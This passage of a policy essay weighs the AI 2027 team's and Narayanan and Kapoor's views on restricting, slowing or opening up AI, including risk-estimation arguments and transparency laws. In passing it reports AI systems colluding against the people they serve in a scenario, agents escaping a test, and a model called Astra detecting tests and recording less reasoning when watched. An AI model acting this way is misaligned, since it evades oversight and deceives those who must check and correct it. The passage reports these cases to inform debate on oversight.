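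Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project disputes the claim that spreading AI widely makes society more adaptable. He suggests that a government wanting to tighten financial sanctions after an attack would prefer to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He also argues that giving defenders better AI doesn't help if that AI is misaligned too. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AI systems ignore the people they are supposed to protect and make a deal with each other.

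Alexander denies that his side wants to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. He says most real proposals restrict corporations or bind countries by treaty. Limiting *how fast* anyone may advance has different effects from limiting *who* may advance. A speed limit for the leaders could help smaller competitors catch up, while a licence that only the leaders could afford would make it harder. Amodei's principles could lead to either, depending on how Congress writes them into law.

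Lifland and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor agree that one country acting alone can gain only a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should use that time to strengthen defences, while Lifland concludes that governments need a treaty.

### When a measure is extraordinary

In May, Narayanan and Kapoor gave three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it targets harms that people anticipate but haven't yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more of these signs apply, the stronger the justification has to be.

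A ban on superintelligence clearly has the first feature. Embedded evaluators have none of these features as long as companies admit the evaluators voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor even accept that testing models that companies submit before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. A legal speed limit would be partly precautionary, though the harm is no longer purely hypothetical after the July break-in. Congress could pass such a limit through ordinary legislation.

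The second sign doesn't fit the proposals well. Narayanan and Kapoor had misuse in mind, where a company makes a tool and a criminal does the damage. If a company's agents escape from its own test, as OpenAI's did, the company is directly responsible, and rules for it are closer to safety rules for a chemical plant. Their argument against extraordinary measures therefore applies much more strongly to bans on open models than to rules for how a laboratory tests its agents.

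Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still doubt the need for a limit on the speed of AI development. Amodei's first reason for slowing down is that AI is accelerating AI research, but in August they published evidence that, by their own summary, shows agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

### Acting on a risk that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero. They put an impact by the asteroid YR4 in the same category, but not nuclear war. This distinction reflects a dispute over whether governments should base policy on probabilities of an AI catastrophe at all.

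In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of AI catastrophe should not be assessed by the usual method, which multiplies the loss by its probability and compares the result with the cost of prevention. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no records of similar events, as an insurer has for car crashes, and no exact model, as a poker player has of the deck. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

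Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the policy is worthwhile when

*p* × 0.1 × 1,000 > 1,

which means when *p* is above 1 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should reject it, and someone who says 10 per cent should accept it. The calculation has only restated their disagreement. But if the policy cost 0.01 units, the threshold would fall to 0.01 per cent, and both should accept it. Rough probabilities can therefore justify cheap precautions even when they can't settle an argument about expensive ones.

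Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nobody knows whether the policy would remove a tenth of the risk, a problem the formula obscures. Restricting AI might increase the total danger if it weakened defences against other attacks, and a better estimate of *p* wouldn't show whether that would happen.

Alexander answers that nuclear war has the same problems. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either. This criticism is fair, because they demand a firmer basis for one kind of harm than for others. But it doesn't make the estimates of AI risk more reliable, and Alexander grants that the AI case is more difficult than the nuclear one,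 though he says the difference is one of degree.

Alexander's main example is a column that Tyler Cowen published on 3 March 2020. Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated from the spread of the new coronavirus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters", who thought that the world seldom changes so quickly. The base-raters pointed out that the growthers' forecast relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily elsewhere. Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor reason much as the base-raters did, and that both mistake great uncertainty for certainty that nothing will happen.

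The example works against anyone who wants every assumption proved before acting, but it is less convincing about AI in particular. By March 2020 the virus was already killing people, and the growthers had only to assume that it would continue as before. AI's measured curves show rising ability at tasks. The dispute is over whether this will lead to a system that successfully resists its owners, which no curve yet measures. One correct alarm is also weak evidence of how often alarms are correct. Alexander raises this objection himself, citing the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and replies that he only wants people to use their best judgement under uncertainty.

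He may also have read too much into the word "speculative". He concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend ignoring such risks, and they want governments to fund research on them. That position is consistent with the attention people gave to the asteroid YR4.

The asteroid is a poor guide to AI for a different reason. Astronomers could expect an answer years before 2032, and observing the asteroid could not change its behavior. With AI, the answer may come too late or not at all. According to Rodriguez, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. If better tests take time to develop, slowing down is one way to follow Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to reduce the uncertainty first.

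They also argue from legitimacy that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good reason to require strong public support for a ban, as the Statement on Superintelligence does. As a general rule, though, the principle would block too much, and Alexander asks whether laws against discrimination by AI would meet it. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but many of them may be thinking of jobs or data centres, so the figure doesn't show that they accept the case for a ban.

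### What each policy would do in each world

The table sets out what a policy would probably achieve if one worldview or the other turned out to be right.

| Policy | If the superintelligence worldview is right | If the normal-technology worldview is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Restriction of who may build or release powerful AI** | Governments have fewer projects to watch, but one of those few could still lose control | A few companies gain power, software shares the same flaws, and defenders lose tools |
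| **A slower frontier for everyone** | Researchers gain time for alignment, provided that rivals slow down too | Benefits arrive later; a few weeks cost little, a long ban a great deal |
| **Resilience through screening, security and early warning** | It limits the damage from early, weaker systems and may fail against a far more capable one | It is the main protection, and it helps against dangers that don't involve AI |
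| **Resilience through open models and competition** | Dangerous systems become harder to contain | More people can defend themselves, and no single failure affects everyone |
| **Transparency** | The public may learn of an intelligence explosion before it is over | Regulators get better evidence about real harms |
| **Auditing** | Outsiders can check promises to slow down, though a deceptive model might fool them | Outsiders catch negligence and ordinary faults, unless audits become paperwork |

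Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prefer policies that at least do no harm if their assumptions prove wrong. Neither restriction nor open models meets that standard, but they still recommend that governments cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course. They can argue that a ban limits freedom while permission doesn't. But promoting open models is still a bet that AI is a normal technology, and it is hard to reverse because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

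### What both teams endorsed, and what became of it

In their joint statement in Asterisk, the two teams agreed on more policy than this dispute suggests. They consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. The *AI 2027* team might accept such control later, for systems rigorously shown to be safe. Both teams want governments to hire people who understand AI, and they think AI's spread through the economy is generally good.

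Their most detailed requests are about openness. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should examine models during and after training. Whistleblowers should get stronger protection, and outside safety researchers should get a safe harbour, a guarantee that companies won't punish them for testing a product.

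Two states have now put some of this into law. California's SB 53, which the governor signed a few weeks before the joint statement, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Publication has limits, however. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own, and he worries that companies could easily game risk reports.

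Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours, although both camps wanted all three. The White House accord has since added a promise of external auditors, but the promise is not legally binding. The request to keep AI away from critical decisions seems to have produced no comparable law or pledge. AI companies are moving in the opposite direction, with models doing more of the research under human supervision.

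Both teams want information about new capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly, to guard against a secret intelligence explosion. Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to this so far. But Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.
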